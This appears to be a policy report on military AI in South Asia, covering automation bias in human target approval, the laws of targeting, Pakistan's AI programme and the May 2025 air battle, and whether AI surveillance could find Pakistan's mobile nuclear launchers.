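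The last requirement, Deccan Herald argues, is that a human in the loop must have a meaningful veto and not just a symbolic role at the end of a strike. An officer can lose that veto in practice even if the rules still grant it. If approval takes one click while refusal takes a written explanation, and the officer will be blamed if a launcher escapes, refusals will be rare. An army could look for this problem by recording how often officers reject recommendations. An officer who accepted 200 out of 200 probably wasn't checking them, although the recommendations may have been unusually good.

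### Experiments on automation bias

People often fail to check a machine even when the evidence against it is in front of them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by having 80 students watch gauges and respond to events in a simulated flight task. Half also had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

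When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. The equivalent errors for an officer approving targets would be overlooking a school on the map because the software gave no warning, and approving a target the software labelled a launcher when the video showed a lorry.

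Trained professionals make the same mistakes as students. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put experienced airline pilots in a simulator and showed them a false engine-fire message while the other engine readings stayed normal. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had not shown.

In a larger experiment for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-trust it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make officers worse at checking AI advice. None of the three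 experiments put anyone under fire or asked them to approve a lethal attack, so the percentages point to a risk for the Indian army but don't predict how its officers would perform.

### Twenty targets in an hour, then two hundred

Suppose an officer has one hour to approve a list of targets that software has ranked. In a basic check of one target, the officer reads why the software chose it (20 seconds), compares its position with a map of homes, hospitals and other protected sites (30 seconds), watches recent drone video (60 seconds), and weighs the likely harm to civilians against the military value of the strike (40 seconds). That takes two and a half minutes. These times are invented, and a real check on a target in a town could take hours.

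| | 20 targets | 200 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for each target | 3 minutes | 18 seconds |
| Time needed for a basic check of all of them | 50 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Targets the officer can check in the hour | all 20 | 24 |
| False targets, if 94% of the list is right | about 1 | 12 |
| False targets, if 45% of the list is right | 11 | 110 |

The officer is formally in the loop whether there are 20 targets or 200. With 20, the officer can check every one and has ten minutes left, enough to phone an analyst about two doubtful cases. With 200, the time for each target runs out before the officer finishes reading why the software chose it.

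The officer with 200 targets could keep control by checking 24 and refusing the other 176. If 94 per cent of the listed targets are correct and a basic check catches three in four of the false ones, fewer than one false target would probably remain among the 24. Approving the whole list at a glance would let through all 12 false targets on it. But refusing 176 targets during a battle takes more authority than most officers have, and the commander may have bought the software in order to strike all 200.

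Reviewers would also do better to start with targets that are near homes or may have a nuclear role, because mistakes there would do the most damage. If they start at the top of the list, they will spend the hour on the targets the software rated highest, which may be the ones with the highest confidence scores.

More staff would help. If one target in ten needs a five-minute call, the average check takes three minutes, so ten officers could handle 200 targets in an hour. Armies spread this work among analysts, lawyers and commanders, so a senior officer who spends 18 seconds on a target may be relying on hours of checking by others. Those staff then need the same time and independent evidence that an officer checking alone would need.

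Giving officers more time would not by itself remove automation bias. If they followed wrong advice as often as the students did, they would approve about eight of the 12 false targets even with contrary evidence on the screen. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff watch. An army could add known false targets to the list in exercises and measure how many its officers caught. India has not said whether it does this. It said that a human stayed in the loop in 2025 but gave no figures on targets per officer or on refusals.

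### What the law asks of the person approving an attack

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that minimize harm to civilians. They must not launch an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

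India and Pakistan are both parties to the 1949 Geneva Conventions but not to the protocol, which Pakistan signed in 1977 but has not ratified and India has not signed. The main duties bind both countries through customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists verification, proportionality and cancellation among these rules in *Customary International Humanitarian Law* (2005). India told the UN that distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to all means of warfare, and that human judgement is essential to complying with them. It does not accept human rights law as a further source of duties in armed conflict, according to *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025) by the Permanent Mission of India to the UN.

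"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, so the law sets no minimum number of seconds for verifying a target. An air-defence crew facing a missile may have only a few seconds, and a quick decision can be lawful. Spending only 18 seconds on an ammunition depot that will still be there tomorrow is much harder to defend. Planners who give one officer 200 targets to check in an hour, or 18 seconds each, have created the shortage of time themselves, and the duty to verify also applies to them.

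India told the UN that it supports the view that AI could improve compliance with the law, and a program that marks every hospital near a target would do so. Proportionality is harder to hand over to software, because it requires a judgement about how much a particular strike is worth at that point in the campaign, and ranking targets by threat or confidence does not provide that judgement.

None of these rules requires anyone to consider whether an attack will lead to a wider war, and ETAI's published principles don't mention escalation either. An Indian officer could therefore comply with both the law and the framework and still set off the kind of inadvertent escalation that analysts feared after the strike on Nur Khan.

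### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the protocol applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers typically ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a crew can direct it at a specific military target. For an autonomous weapon, the answer to the last question depends on how the weapon performs in the places where the army means to use it. The article does not require a state to publish its findings or let anyone else check them.

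Article 36 does not bind India or Pakistan as a treaty rule, and the ICRC's 2005 study does not list weapons review as a customary one. The ICRC has argued separately that every state needs such reviews to be sure its weapons are lawful. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), including both countries, endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One calls for a legal determination on new weapons, but only "in accordance with States' obligations under international law", so it probably adds no duty for a state outside the protocol. Neither country appears to have published a review procedure, and Pillay calls on India to establish "robust domestic legal review processes".

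Lawyers also disagree about whether a review must cover decision-support software. A program that only marks a map doesn't fire weapons, but it can determine what an army attacks. Shinghal took the broader view, saying that an AI-enabled system "is not a software, it's a weapon" and needs trials in contested conditions. Athena AI, an Australian company, took a similar approach to a military decision aid. It worked with a weapons-review firm to show that the software complied with the armed forces' targeting process, according to *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022).

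Software that changes after delivery needs more than one review. Unlike a shell, whose properties are fixed at the factory, a model like ECAS may behave differently after the army retrains it on new signals. Gowri points to a proposal by the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, to review systems repeatedly during development and carry out further assessments once they are in use. This would be hard to combine with the Indian army's plan to deploy validated AI within 24 hours. Reviewers might manage it if they agreed in advance which changes were minor, such as a new map layer, and which had to wait for a new test, such as retraining the model that labels missile launchers.

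## Pakistan's military AI programme

Pakistan has published even less than India about how it tests or supervises military AI. Its armed forces have opened research centres, announced an AI-themed exercise and credited a home-built network with success in the air battle of 7 May 2025. Most of the detail comes from the military's press wing, an air force magazine and researchers at institutes in Islamabad, and these sources rarely explain what the software does.

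### The air force's AI centre

The Pakistan Air Force opened its Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing (CENTAIC) in August 2020. Dawn reported that the air chief at the time said the aim was to bring AI into the service's operations. The fullest description of the centre is *CENTAIC’s Transformation Under PAF NASTP* (2024), an article in the air force magazine Second to None. An air commodore from the fighter branch heads the centre. One directorate builds tools to reduce staff's mental workload, and another works on transcribing speech and recognising objects in satellite images.

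Image recognition matters most for escalation. A program that counts aircraft on an Indian runway could warn Pakistan of an Indian attack, but it could also pick targets for a Pakistani attack. The magazine reported that the centre had delivered prototypes, but not that any unit was using them.

CENTAIC was short of money and staff from the start. The air force could not train enough specialists or pay experienced developers by itself, so in July 2021 it moved the centre into its new technology park, where universities and companies share the work. The centre also discussed a joint laboratory with a Turkish aerospace company that would teach aircraft to operate autonomously through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The magazine described the laboratory only as a possible venture.

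The centre's other reported interest is cognitive electronic warfare. An ordinary jammer matches a radar's signal to a stored list and responds with a technique that engineers chose in advance, while a cognitive jammer uses machine learning to recognise unfamiliar signals and choose its own response. Mirza and Mujahid (2025), in *AI Arms Race And Strategic Stability Between India And Pakistan*, describe a programme of this kind under CENTAIC. The article appeared in the journal of the Islamabad Policy Research Institute, a think tank with ties to the Pakistani government. An opinion article in The News, co-written by a researcher at the Islamabad think tank CISS, mentions only a course on the subject. Mirza and Mujahid also repeat an Indian analyst's belief that Pakistan used the technology in combat in February 2019, 18 months before CENTAIC opened.

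### The Golden Eagle exercise

In February 2026 the air force held an exercise called Golden Eagle in southern Pakistan. According to Dawn's *PAF successfully completes ‘Golden Eagle’ training exercise* (2026), the military's press wing said the exercise focused on "AI-enabled and net-centric operations" under a single command centre in Islamabad. The highlight was crewed and uncrewed aircraft operating together. Geo News' *PAF conducts Exercise Golden Eagle* quotes a fuller version of the statement, which mentions loitering munitions and "deep-reach killer drones".

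The press wing did not say what the AI did, which drones took part or who controlled them. In the simplest form of this teaming, operators on the ground fly drones ahead of the jets on an agreed timetable. In the most demanding form, a fighter pilot gives a drone a task and its software works out the route and the attack. A year after the May 2025 battle, Quwa, a site that specialises in Pakistani defence, judged in *How the AWACS-Guided BVR Narrative Was Built* that the air force still wanted to acquire seamless teaming and that the data links for it were probably in development. The February exercise was therefore probably closer to the simple form.

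### The army and the new rocket force

Pakistan's army set up a Cyber Command in 2022. It includes the Army Centre of Emerging Technologies, which works on AI for cyber operations, according to Mirza and Mujahid. Khan, writing for APLN, says the army is also investing in AI-enabled surveillance and drones, mainly to counter India's lead, but does not name any system in service.

In September 2026 the defence ministry placed a limited order for drones with Powerus, an American company that sells autonomous aircraft and boats. Outlook India's *US Drones For Pakistan* reports that the company disclosed neither the models nor the price, and that a separate memorandum on autonomous technology does not oblige Pakistan to buy more. It is therefore impossible to tell how autonomous the drones are.

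Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif announced the Army Rocket Force Command on 13 August 2025. It will operate conventional ballistic and cruise missiles against targets far behind the front, according to Dawn's *New 'rocket force' to bolster strike capability* (2025). Mandal's *Pakistan establishes rocket force, unveils new missile*, published by the defence publisher Janes, notes that Sharif did not say which missiles it would have. The announcements did not mention AI, but someone has to find targets for missiles that fly hundreds of kilometres, and CENTAIC's image-recognition software would suit that job.

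A security official quoted in Arab News' *PM announces creation of missile command in Pakistan army* (2025) said that Pakistan's rocket force would have its own command for conventional war. This could reduce the risk that India mistakes a conventional missile for a nuclear one, but only if Pakistan also gives the force its own bases and missile types, because a radar operator cannot see which command fired a missile. The concept appears to follow China's rocket force, according to Outlook India's *Pakistan Forms Army Rocket Force Command To Boost Combat Capabilities*. China's force also operates nuclear missiles, so copying it closely would lose the benefit of keeping conventional and nuclear missiles separate.

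### How the air force linked its aircraft in May 2025

On 7 May 2025, Pakistani fighters shot down at least one Indian Rafale at very long range. *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear* (Shah and Patel, 2025), a Reuters report, reconstructs the battle from interviews with eight Pakistani and two Indian officials, all anonymous. Four of the Pakistani officials said the air force had linked sensors on the ground, in the air and in space to build a "kill chain", a sequence from detecting a target to hitting it.

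The chain started with a Swedish-made surveillance aircraft, a Saab 2000 with an Erieye radar, which tracked the Indian formations from well inside Pakistan. A Pakistani-developed radio network, Data Link 17, passed the tracks to Chinese-made J-10C fighters closer to the border, so the fighters could approach with their own radars off, which made them harder to detect. The surveillance crew assigned targets, and the J-10C pilots fired Chinese PL-15 missiles from 160 to 200 km away.

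A missile fired from that distance needs updates on the target's position until it is close enough to use its own radar. At an average of Mach 3, it takes about 200 seconds to fly 180 km, and in that time a fighter moving at 250 metres per second travels 50 km.

Analysts disagree about what guided the missile. Michael Dahm, an American specialist on China's military, suggested in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Biggest News from India-Pakistan Air Battle* that the surveillance aircraft had guided it directly. Later writers added that the guidance went through a Chinese data link called XS-3. Quwa traced this claim to an abstract description in a Chinese trade newspaper, Dahm's cautious reconstruction and an Indian journalist's inference, and found that no official source had confirmed it. A Pakistani pilot told the journalist Alan Warnes that the J-10C's own radar had locked on and updated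 the missile. The pilot's account is more plausible because most of the claimed ranges are within that radar's reach of about 200 km. It also fits Reuters' version if the pilots approached with their radars off and switched them on to fire.

Neither version requires AI. Data links and shared radar tracks are conventional software, and Quwa dates the design of Pakistan's link to the late 2000s and early 2010s. Shah and Patel do not mention AI, and attribute the loss of the Rafale mainly to an Indian intelligence failure, because Indian pilots thought the PL-15 could reach only about 150 km. On the anniversary, the air chief, Zaheer Sidhu, credited an "indigenous" kill chain and a resilient communications network (Rehman 2026, *Air Chief Marshal Sidhu reveals details of PAF kill chain*). As reported, he did not mention AI either, although he also claimed the destruction of an S-400 battery,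 for which Clary saw no real evidence.

Mirza and Mujahid nevertheless call the conflict the first in which two states used AI effectively against each other. They write that "it is believed" that cognitive electronic warfare helped Pakistan, without naming anyone who confirmed it. AI use would be most plausible in electronic attack. Pakistani officials told Reuters that they had disrupted Indian sensors and communications, though an ordinary jammer without AI could also have done this. Indian officials conceded some disruption to the Sukhoi jets but not to the Rafales.

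People made the main decisions that night. A Pakistani official who was in the operations room told Reuters that Sidhu had ordered staff to target the Rafales, and pilots then fired the missiles.

| Part of the programme | How far it has got | Evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data Link 17 network | Used in combat in May 2025 | None |
| Satellite-image recognition | Prototypes by 2024 | The air force describes it as AI |
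| Cognitive electronic warfare | A course or programme; combat use unconfirmed | No technical details |
| Crewed and uncrewed aircraft together | Exercise in February 2026 | The military says so, without details |
| Army Centre of Emerging Technologies | Open since 2022 | Research on cyber operations |
| Joint laboratory with Turkey | Proposal | Would study autonomous flight |
| Army Rocket Force Command | Announced in August 2025 | None |

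The network also creates a nuclear risk, because it depends on a few surveillance aircraft that give Pakistan early warning of low-flying cruise missiles. Officials on both sides told Reuters that India hit one in a hangar on 10 May. If India destroyed these aircraft to weaken Pakistan's fighters, it would also cut that warning.

### What China supplied

China made the fighters and missiles that Pakistan used against India, and it has admitted sending people to keep the aircraft working. In May 2026, engineers from China's state aircraft manufacturer told Chinese state television that they had given technical support on site, according to Choi and Zhang's *China confirms it helped Pakistan’s air force during war with India*. The Pioneer's *China admits backing Pakistan during conflict with India* reports that their job was to make sure the aircraft "performed at full combat potential".

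India has accused China of doing much more. In July 2025 Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, the deputy army chief, said that Pakistan had received "live inputs" from China. He argued that the Pakistani side had known, during talks between the two armies' heads of operations, that an important Indian weapon was ready for use. Dawn reported that Pakistan's army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, called the allegation "irresponsible and incorrect".

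Pakistan's knowledge that the weapon was ready is weak evidence of Chinese help, since it might have come from Pakistan's own sensors or informants. According to The Wire, General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, said in 2026 that claims about targeting data sent over secure links were speculation, though he did not rule them out. The engineers' interview does not settle the matter, because technicians who repair a radar do not necessarily pass on satellite images. If China sent such images, its analysts may have used AI to process them, but nobody has published evidence of that.

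India's belief could still affect a future crisis. If Indian commanders think Pakistan is using Chinese satellites for surveillance, they may conclude that destroying Pakistan's own sensors is not enough, and interfering with a Chinese satellite would bring a third nuclear power into the conflict.

Pakistan is trying to depend less on Chinese equipment. *Pakistan Joins Air-to-Air Missile Club With Successful Test Of Fa’az* (Newdick, 2026) reported that the country tested its own air-to-air missile in November 2026 while continuing to field advanced Chinese ones.

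### Rules for Pakistan's own systems

Pakistan supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons but does not appear to have published its own rules on human control. Second to None mentions a "robust AI governance framework" for CENTAIC's work, without describing its contents or naming anyone who enforces it. The civilian technology ministry's draft AI policy did not contain the word "military" when Mirza and Mujahid reviewed it in 2025. Classified rules may exist. The National Command Authority makes Pakistan's nuclear decisions, but that role does not determine who controls a conventional drone.

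The gap matters most for the loitering munitions in Golden Eagle. The military said the munitions had operated in a "degraded environment", which normally includes jamming. Pakistan has not said whether a munition that loses its operator's signal turns back, flies on to fixed coordinates or selects a target itself. It has also not said who chooses between these settings before launch.

### The arms-race argument

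Pakistani writers commonly argue that India's lead forces Pakistan to follow. Mirza and Mujahid base their version of this argument on the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself because it cannot be sure of its rival's intentions. The rival cannot tell whether the weapons are for defence or attack, so it arms too, and both end up less safe.

By this argument, Indian AI software for surveillance and targeting makes Pakistani forces easier to find and gives them less time to react. Pakistan could automate its defences to react faster, or move its forces around to make them harder to find. It could also threaten nuclear use earlier, which costs much less than matching Indian technology.

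Each response could worsen a crisis. Automation leaves less time for checking, India could mistake dispersal for preparation to fire, and an early nuclear threat is hard to withdraw without looking weak. In the Pakistani opinion essay *The New Battlefield*, Tareen (2026) argues that the side that uses machines to decide will usually strike first, and that every conflict increases the pressure to remove people from the final decision. Tareen offers no example from South Asia. The battle of 7 May gives the argument little support, because Pakistan's advantage came from better information and a longer-range missile, and people still made the decision to fire.

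India does have a lead. It created its task force on military AI in 2018, two years before Pakistan opened CENTAIC. Mirza and Mujahid cite an index of national AI capacity that ranks India 10th and Pakistan 76th. They also cite an Indian plan to invest $1.25 billion in AI, but that money is for a national programme with mainly civilian aims and is a poor measure of the military threat to Pakistan.

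Mirza and Mujahid also contradict themselves. They define a security dilemma as a rivalry in which neither side has malicious intentions, but write that India is trying to dominate the region. Their call for confidence-building measures makes more sense if India only wants security, because hotlines and agreed limits could then reassure both sides. If India wants dominance, reassurance will achieve much less, and Pakistan's military build-up is ordinary deterrence.

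Events since 2025 give the argument mixed support. Pakistan responded to its losses by creating a rocket force for conventional war, which its leaders could use before threatening nuclear strikes. This counts against the prediction that they would make nuclear threats earlier, although conventional strikes deep inside India could themselves escalate the conflict. India is also copying Pakistan. Indian officials told Shah and Patel that India was building a similar network of sensors and aircraft, and that the work was harder because India buys aircraft from many countries. Pakistan designed its data link years before India organised its military AI programme, so the link cannot have been a response to Indian AI.

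### China, terrorism and scarce resources

Indian writers deny that their country's military AI programme is mainly about Pakistan. The Caravan's *The Dragon in the Room* (2026) argues that India no longer faces Pakistan as a separate threat, and cites the Chinese engineers' disclosure as evidence. Mirza and Mujahid partly concede this. They describe India as a counterweight to China, and report that it has placed 140 AI-based surveillance systems along its borders with both countries and uses AI against militants. India could still use software against Pakistan that it built to counter China or fight militants.

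Both governments can use terrorism to justify military AI. India says it needs better surveillance because Pakistan sponsors militants, while Pakistan accuses India of supporting armed groups in Balochistan and the north-west. Tareen fears that AI will make such groups cheaper to run and easier to disown. If each side blames the other for militant attacks, tools that both describe as defensive will give each more ways to retaliate.

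Limited funding may slow the race. Sidhu spoke in February 2026 of modernising "despite fiscal constraints", according to The News' *‘Swift Retort’ anniversary* (2026). In 2018 Pakistan's national robotics centre received $1.67 million for three AI projects. Mirza and Mujahid also cite weak links between universities and industry as an obstacle, and they warn that India could exhaust Pakistan by drawing it into costly competition. They advise Pakistan to choose a few useful projects instead of matching everything India builds.

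India has shortages too, though of a different kind. R. K. S. Bhadauria, a former Indian air chief, told a 2026 conference of Indian defence think tanks that the country had significant gaps in its own AI data, algorithms and intellectual property, according to CAPSS (2026). Even Mirza and Mujahid, who stress India's lead, say the country is slow to integrate AI into its most important military systems.

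Limited resources may leave Pakistan with fewer systems, but not necessarily safer ones. Testing is expensive, and it is easy to cut because a drone that has passed one demonstration looks much like one that has passed a thousand trials. Buying from abroad avoids some development costs, but a foreign manufacturer may have tested its software on different terrain and against different equipment, so Pakistan would still have to pay for its own trials.

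## AI surveillance and the survival of mobile nuclear missiles

All the nuclear-capable ballistic missiles that Pakistan has in service are carried on and launched from lorries. These launchers can survive an attack only if the attacker doesn't know where they are. If India could track them with satellites, drones and software that sorts through the images, it might destroy much of Pakistan's arsenal on the ground. If Pakistani leaders feared such an attack, they might take dangerous steps in a crisis, even if India could not carry it out.

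### Why Pakistan relies on mobile launchers

Pakistan's alternatives to mobile launchers are limited. An attacker can measure the position of a fixed missile silo years in advance. Pakistan's sea-based nuclear force is only beginning, and the Mirage aircraft most likely to carry its nuclear bombs fly from two well-known air bases.

The launchers' peacetime garrisons are not secret either. Kristensen and colleagues count possibly eight or nine, four or five of them near the Indian border, and have found launchers at some of them in commercial satellite images. A launcher in its garage is little safer than a silo, so it has to leave before an attack arrives. The American study *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from CSIS, modelled a United States nuclear strike on China's mobile missiles. In the model, very few missiles survived a peacetime strike, but noticeably more survived if China had already put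 them on alert.

Pakistan would also have to move the warheads. A former head of its missile complex said in 2013 that the country stored each weapon in three or four parts, each at a different site. Convoys would have to bring the parts together in a crisis, and Indian analysts could look for those convoys as well as for the launchers.

### The debate over India's intentions

In 2019 Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang argued that India was developing options for destroying Pakistan's longer-range nuclear missiles. They cited Indian officials' hints about striking first, along with India's more accurate missiles, better sensors and planned missile defences. Those defences might stop the few Pakistani missiles that survived an Indian strike.

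Rajagopalan (2020), in *India and Counterforce*, replied that they had confused several claims. Aiming at Pakistani missiles in retaliation would be consistent with India's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, while a disarming first strike would break it. Retired officials' calls for a new doctrine are, if anything, evidence that the old one still stands. India had officially restated its promise at least 20 times in the previous decade.

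Rajagopalan's best argument is that India had too few missiles to destroy Pakistan's. Depending on the source, India would have to hit 45 to 77 Pakistani missiles, and planners usually assign at least two missiles to each target in case one fails. If India also kept 20 for China, it would need 110 to 174 longer-range missiles, but it had only 54 to 60 nuclear missiles of all ranges.

That arithmetic still counts against a nuclear first strike, since India's roughly 190 warheads are far fewer than twice Pakistan's 170. It applies less to conventional missiles, which India used in May 2025 to hit air bases across Pakistan. A conventional attack on launchers would not break India's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and India can build more conventional missiles without enlarging its nuclear arsenal. But a conventional warhead has to land much closer to its target, so India would need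 to know each launcher's position far more precisely.

Rajagopalan also argued that India had bought its sensors mainly to fight terrorism. This is probably true of RISAT-2, a radar satellite whose launch India brought forward after the 2008 Mumbai attacks, but the satellite can also take images of a missile garrison.

### How India could search for a launcher

A search for mobile missiles would begin at their garrisons. Software can compare each new satellite image with earlier ones and mark changes, such as an open garage or a missing fuel lorry. It can also search thousands of images, far more than analysts could examine by eye, for vehicles of the right length and number of axles. Intercepted radio signals might then show which way a convoy had gone, and a drone could follow it. ECAS, the army's signals-analysis software, does similar work against conventional units, though the army's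 claim of 94 per cent accuracy is unverified.

The software has to be trained on images in which people have labelled the nuclear vehicles and bases. Kristensen and colleagues, who identify these by hand, say their greatest difficulty is the lack of reliable data to check the images against. A program trained on mistaken labels would repeat the mistakes when it analysed new images.

India's satellites were a bigger limitation in 2025. The Straits Times' *India beefing up space-based surveillance after border conflict* reported that days could pass between Indian images of the same area, and that India had bought pictures from American companies to plan its attacks. India probably had too few radar satellites, which work in the dark. The newspaper's claim that India's satellites could not take images at night or through cloud is probably too strong, because *A Dark Matter* (Khan and Kumar,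 2026) reports that India's own satellites supplied most of the images and included radar satellites.

India plans to fill the gap with 52 new satellites, some with cameras and some with radar, by the end of 2029. The government approved ₹26,968 crore (about $3.2 billion) for the programme in 2024, and it is now being implemented, according to Indian Defense News' *52 Satellites, One Mission* (2026). Sources told The Straits Times that the new satellites could cut the time between images from days to a few hours.

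India has also launched EOS-05, which stays above the same part of the earth and can watch the subcontinent continuously. IANS's *India’s EOS-05 satellite could reshape crisis dynamics in subcontinent* (2026) says it could change crises with Pakistan. The satellite is unlikely to find launchers, because from its orbit, about 36,000 km up, a camera would need a mirror some 22 metres wide to make out details one metre across.

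### How far a launcher can travel between sightings

If a satellite photographs a launcher that then drives away at 40 km/h, the launcher could be up to 20 km away in any direction after 30 minutes, and India would have to search a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. Doubling the time would quadruple the area, because the area grows with the square of the distance.

| Time since last sighting | Farthest possible distance | Area to search |
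|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 sq km |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 sq km |
| 1 hour | 40 km | 5,030 sq km |
| 3 hours | 120 km | 45,200 sq km |

After a day of driving, the circle would be larger than Pakistan.

India could not solve this problem by bombarding the whole area. If one nuclear warhead disabled any launcher within 2 km, covering the 30-minute circle would take at least 100 warheads, more than half of India's arsenal, to destroy one launcher. A conventional cruise missile would have to hit the launcher itself. A BrahMos takes about four minutes to fly 200 km, and the launcher could move 2.7 km in that time, so the missile would probably miss unless the launcher had stopped or something was still tracking it and could send the missile its new position.

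A heavy launcher can't drive across fields or over weak bridges, so the search is easier because it can be limited to suitable roads. If the 30-minute circle held one kilometre of suitable road for every ten square kilometres, there would be 126 km of road to check. A drone flying at 200 km/h could cover that in 38 minutes, though the launcher could drive another 25 km in that time.

AI can shorten the time needed to analyse a satellite image, but not the wait for the next one. Suppose analysts need two hours to find a launcher in a new image, while software needs two minutes. By the time the analysts report it, the launcher could be anywhere within about 20,000 square kilometres. With software, that area would be only about six square kilometres. This would greatly help an attack on one launcher just after a satellite has passed. For a disarming strike, however, India would need fresh sightings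 of every launcher at about the same time, and software cannot provide these if the last images of some launchers are a day old. AI will therefore matter more once the new satellites are in orbit.

### The chance of finding them all

Suppose that Pakistan has 30 launchers on the road and that India has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. India's chance of finding all 30 is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent. On average, it would miss three. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding them all, it would need about a 99.6 per cent chance of finding each one.

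These figures are valid only if failures to find launchers are independent, but a single cause could hide many launchers at once. Monsoon cloud might block the cameras' view across a province, or Pakistan might change the habits that the software had learned to recognise. India's average chance of finding each launcher would still be 0.9 if the chance were 0.97 on four days out of five and 0.62 on the fifth.

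| Probability of finding each launcher | Chance of finding all 30 | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, independent | 4% | 3 |
| 0.95, independent | 21% | 1.5 |
| 0.99, independent | 74% | 0.3 |
| 0.90 on average, with good and bad days | 32% | 3 (about 1 on a good day, 11 on a bad day) |

Shared failures thus make a completely successful strike more likely, but an unsuccessful one much worse. An Indian planner who could not tell whether a shared failure had occurred would have a one in five chance of leaving about 11 launchers intact. The software might not reveal the failure, because it cannot count the launchers it has missed.

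Decoys protect launchers by using up the attacker's missiles. Without decoys, India would find about 27 of the 30 launchers and could fire two missiles at each, using 54 of its 60 missiles. If Pakistan added 90 decoys that the software could not tell from real launchers, India would also find about 81 decoys, for a total of 108 targets. It could then fire one missile at each of just over half the targets. Even if every missile worked perfectly, India would hit about 15 real launchers and leave about 15.

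A rational Indian leader would be unlikely to accept any of these results. Three surviving launchers could mean three nuclear explosions in Indian cities. Rajagopalan notes that nine Indian cities have more than five million people, and that India's missile defences would cover only Delhi and perhaps one or two others. Pakistan would also have any surviving aircraft and cruise missiles. On these numbers, better surveillance does little to make a disarming strike attractive, unless Indian leaders already believe that Pakistan is about to fire.

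### What happened to Iran's launchers

The wars against Iran in 2025 and 2026 are the best recent evidence on whether a modern air force can find mobile missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircrews thought they had destroyed about 80 of Iraq's mobile launchers, but a later American review could not confirm any. Israel claims to have done far better in June 2025, destroying 120 Iranian launchers, about a third of the total, according to CSIS. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) explains that Iran's air defences could not protect the launchers as they left their tunnels, so Israeli aircraft hit them at the entrances and trapped others inside.

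The longer American and Israeli campaign of 2026 also left many launchers intact. After more than a month of bombing, American intelligence thought Iran still had about half of them, according to Middle East Eye's *Iran still maintains half its missile launchers and drones, US assessment finds* (2026). The Pentagon disputed the reported assessment. KQ2, an American television station, reported that Israeli officials put the figure at 20 to 25 per cent, partly because they left out launchers trapped in caves and tunnels. By early May, after Iran had reopened many of its underground sites, American intelligence thought Iran was again fielding about 70 per cent of its launchers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). Decoys made all these counts less certain. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reported that American officials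 did not know how many of the destroyed launchers were real.

India would face a harder task than the United States and Israel did in Iran, where they had weeks, control of the air and an opponent without nuclear weapons. Trapping a launcher underground may be enough in a conventional war, because it reduces the number of missiles fired each day, but a nuclear-armed launcher that is dug out a week later can still destroy a city. India's drones would also have to survive over garrisons such as Khuzdar, hundreds of kilometres inside Pakistan. However, the Iranian wars give Pakistani planners one good reason to worry, because Israel did best against launchers that were just leaving their bases.

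### From fear of detection to dangerous decisions

Khan's argument for APLN, that fear of a disarming attack can be as destabilising as the ability to carry one out, has three premises:

1. Pakistani leaders believe that India can find their launchers or destroy their command system.
2. This belief leads them to disperse the launchers early, give field commanders authority to fire, or threaten to use nuclear weapons first.
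3. Those decisions make nuclear war more likely.

There is good evidence that some Pakistani officials fear a disarming attack. Shireen Mazari, a former federal minister who was in office in 2022, told Dawn that the BrahMos was central to India's plans for pre-emptive strikes and that the missile that landed in Pakistan that year was a deliberate test. The second claim conflicts with the court filings on the accident, but it shows how she interprets Indian technology. She was talking about the missile's speed and precision and did not mention AI. These fears predate India's military AI, which has probably only added to them.

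Fear for its launchers gives Pakistan a strong reason to disperse them early, because no other measure available in a crisis would protect them so quickly. The evidence that it would also delegate authority to fire is much weaker. Kristensen and colleagues describe a centralised system in which the Strategic Plans Division, the body that manages the arsenal, controls the movement of all nuclear forces. Pakistan has not announced any such delegation. It would have more reason to consider delegating if it feared losing its headquarters or communications, because crews on the road might then be unable to receive an order.

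Pakistan has sent nuclear signals in crises, but it has not sent more of them as Indian surveillance has improved. In 2019 a senior official reminded India what the National Command Authority was and promised a "surprise". On 3 May 2025, four days before India's strikes, Pakistan tested the Abdali, a short-range missile that it says can carry a nuclear warhead. Yet Clary judged that there was less open nuclear signalling in May 2025 than in many earlier crises. Pakistan can also respond to better surveillance in peacetime, by building tunnels, decoys and more launchers. These measures are expensive and may contribute to an arms race, but they do not require leaders to decide in a hurry.

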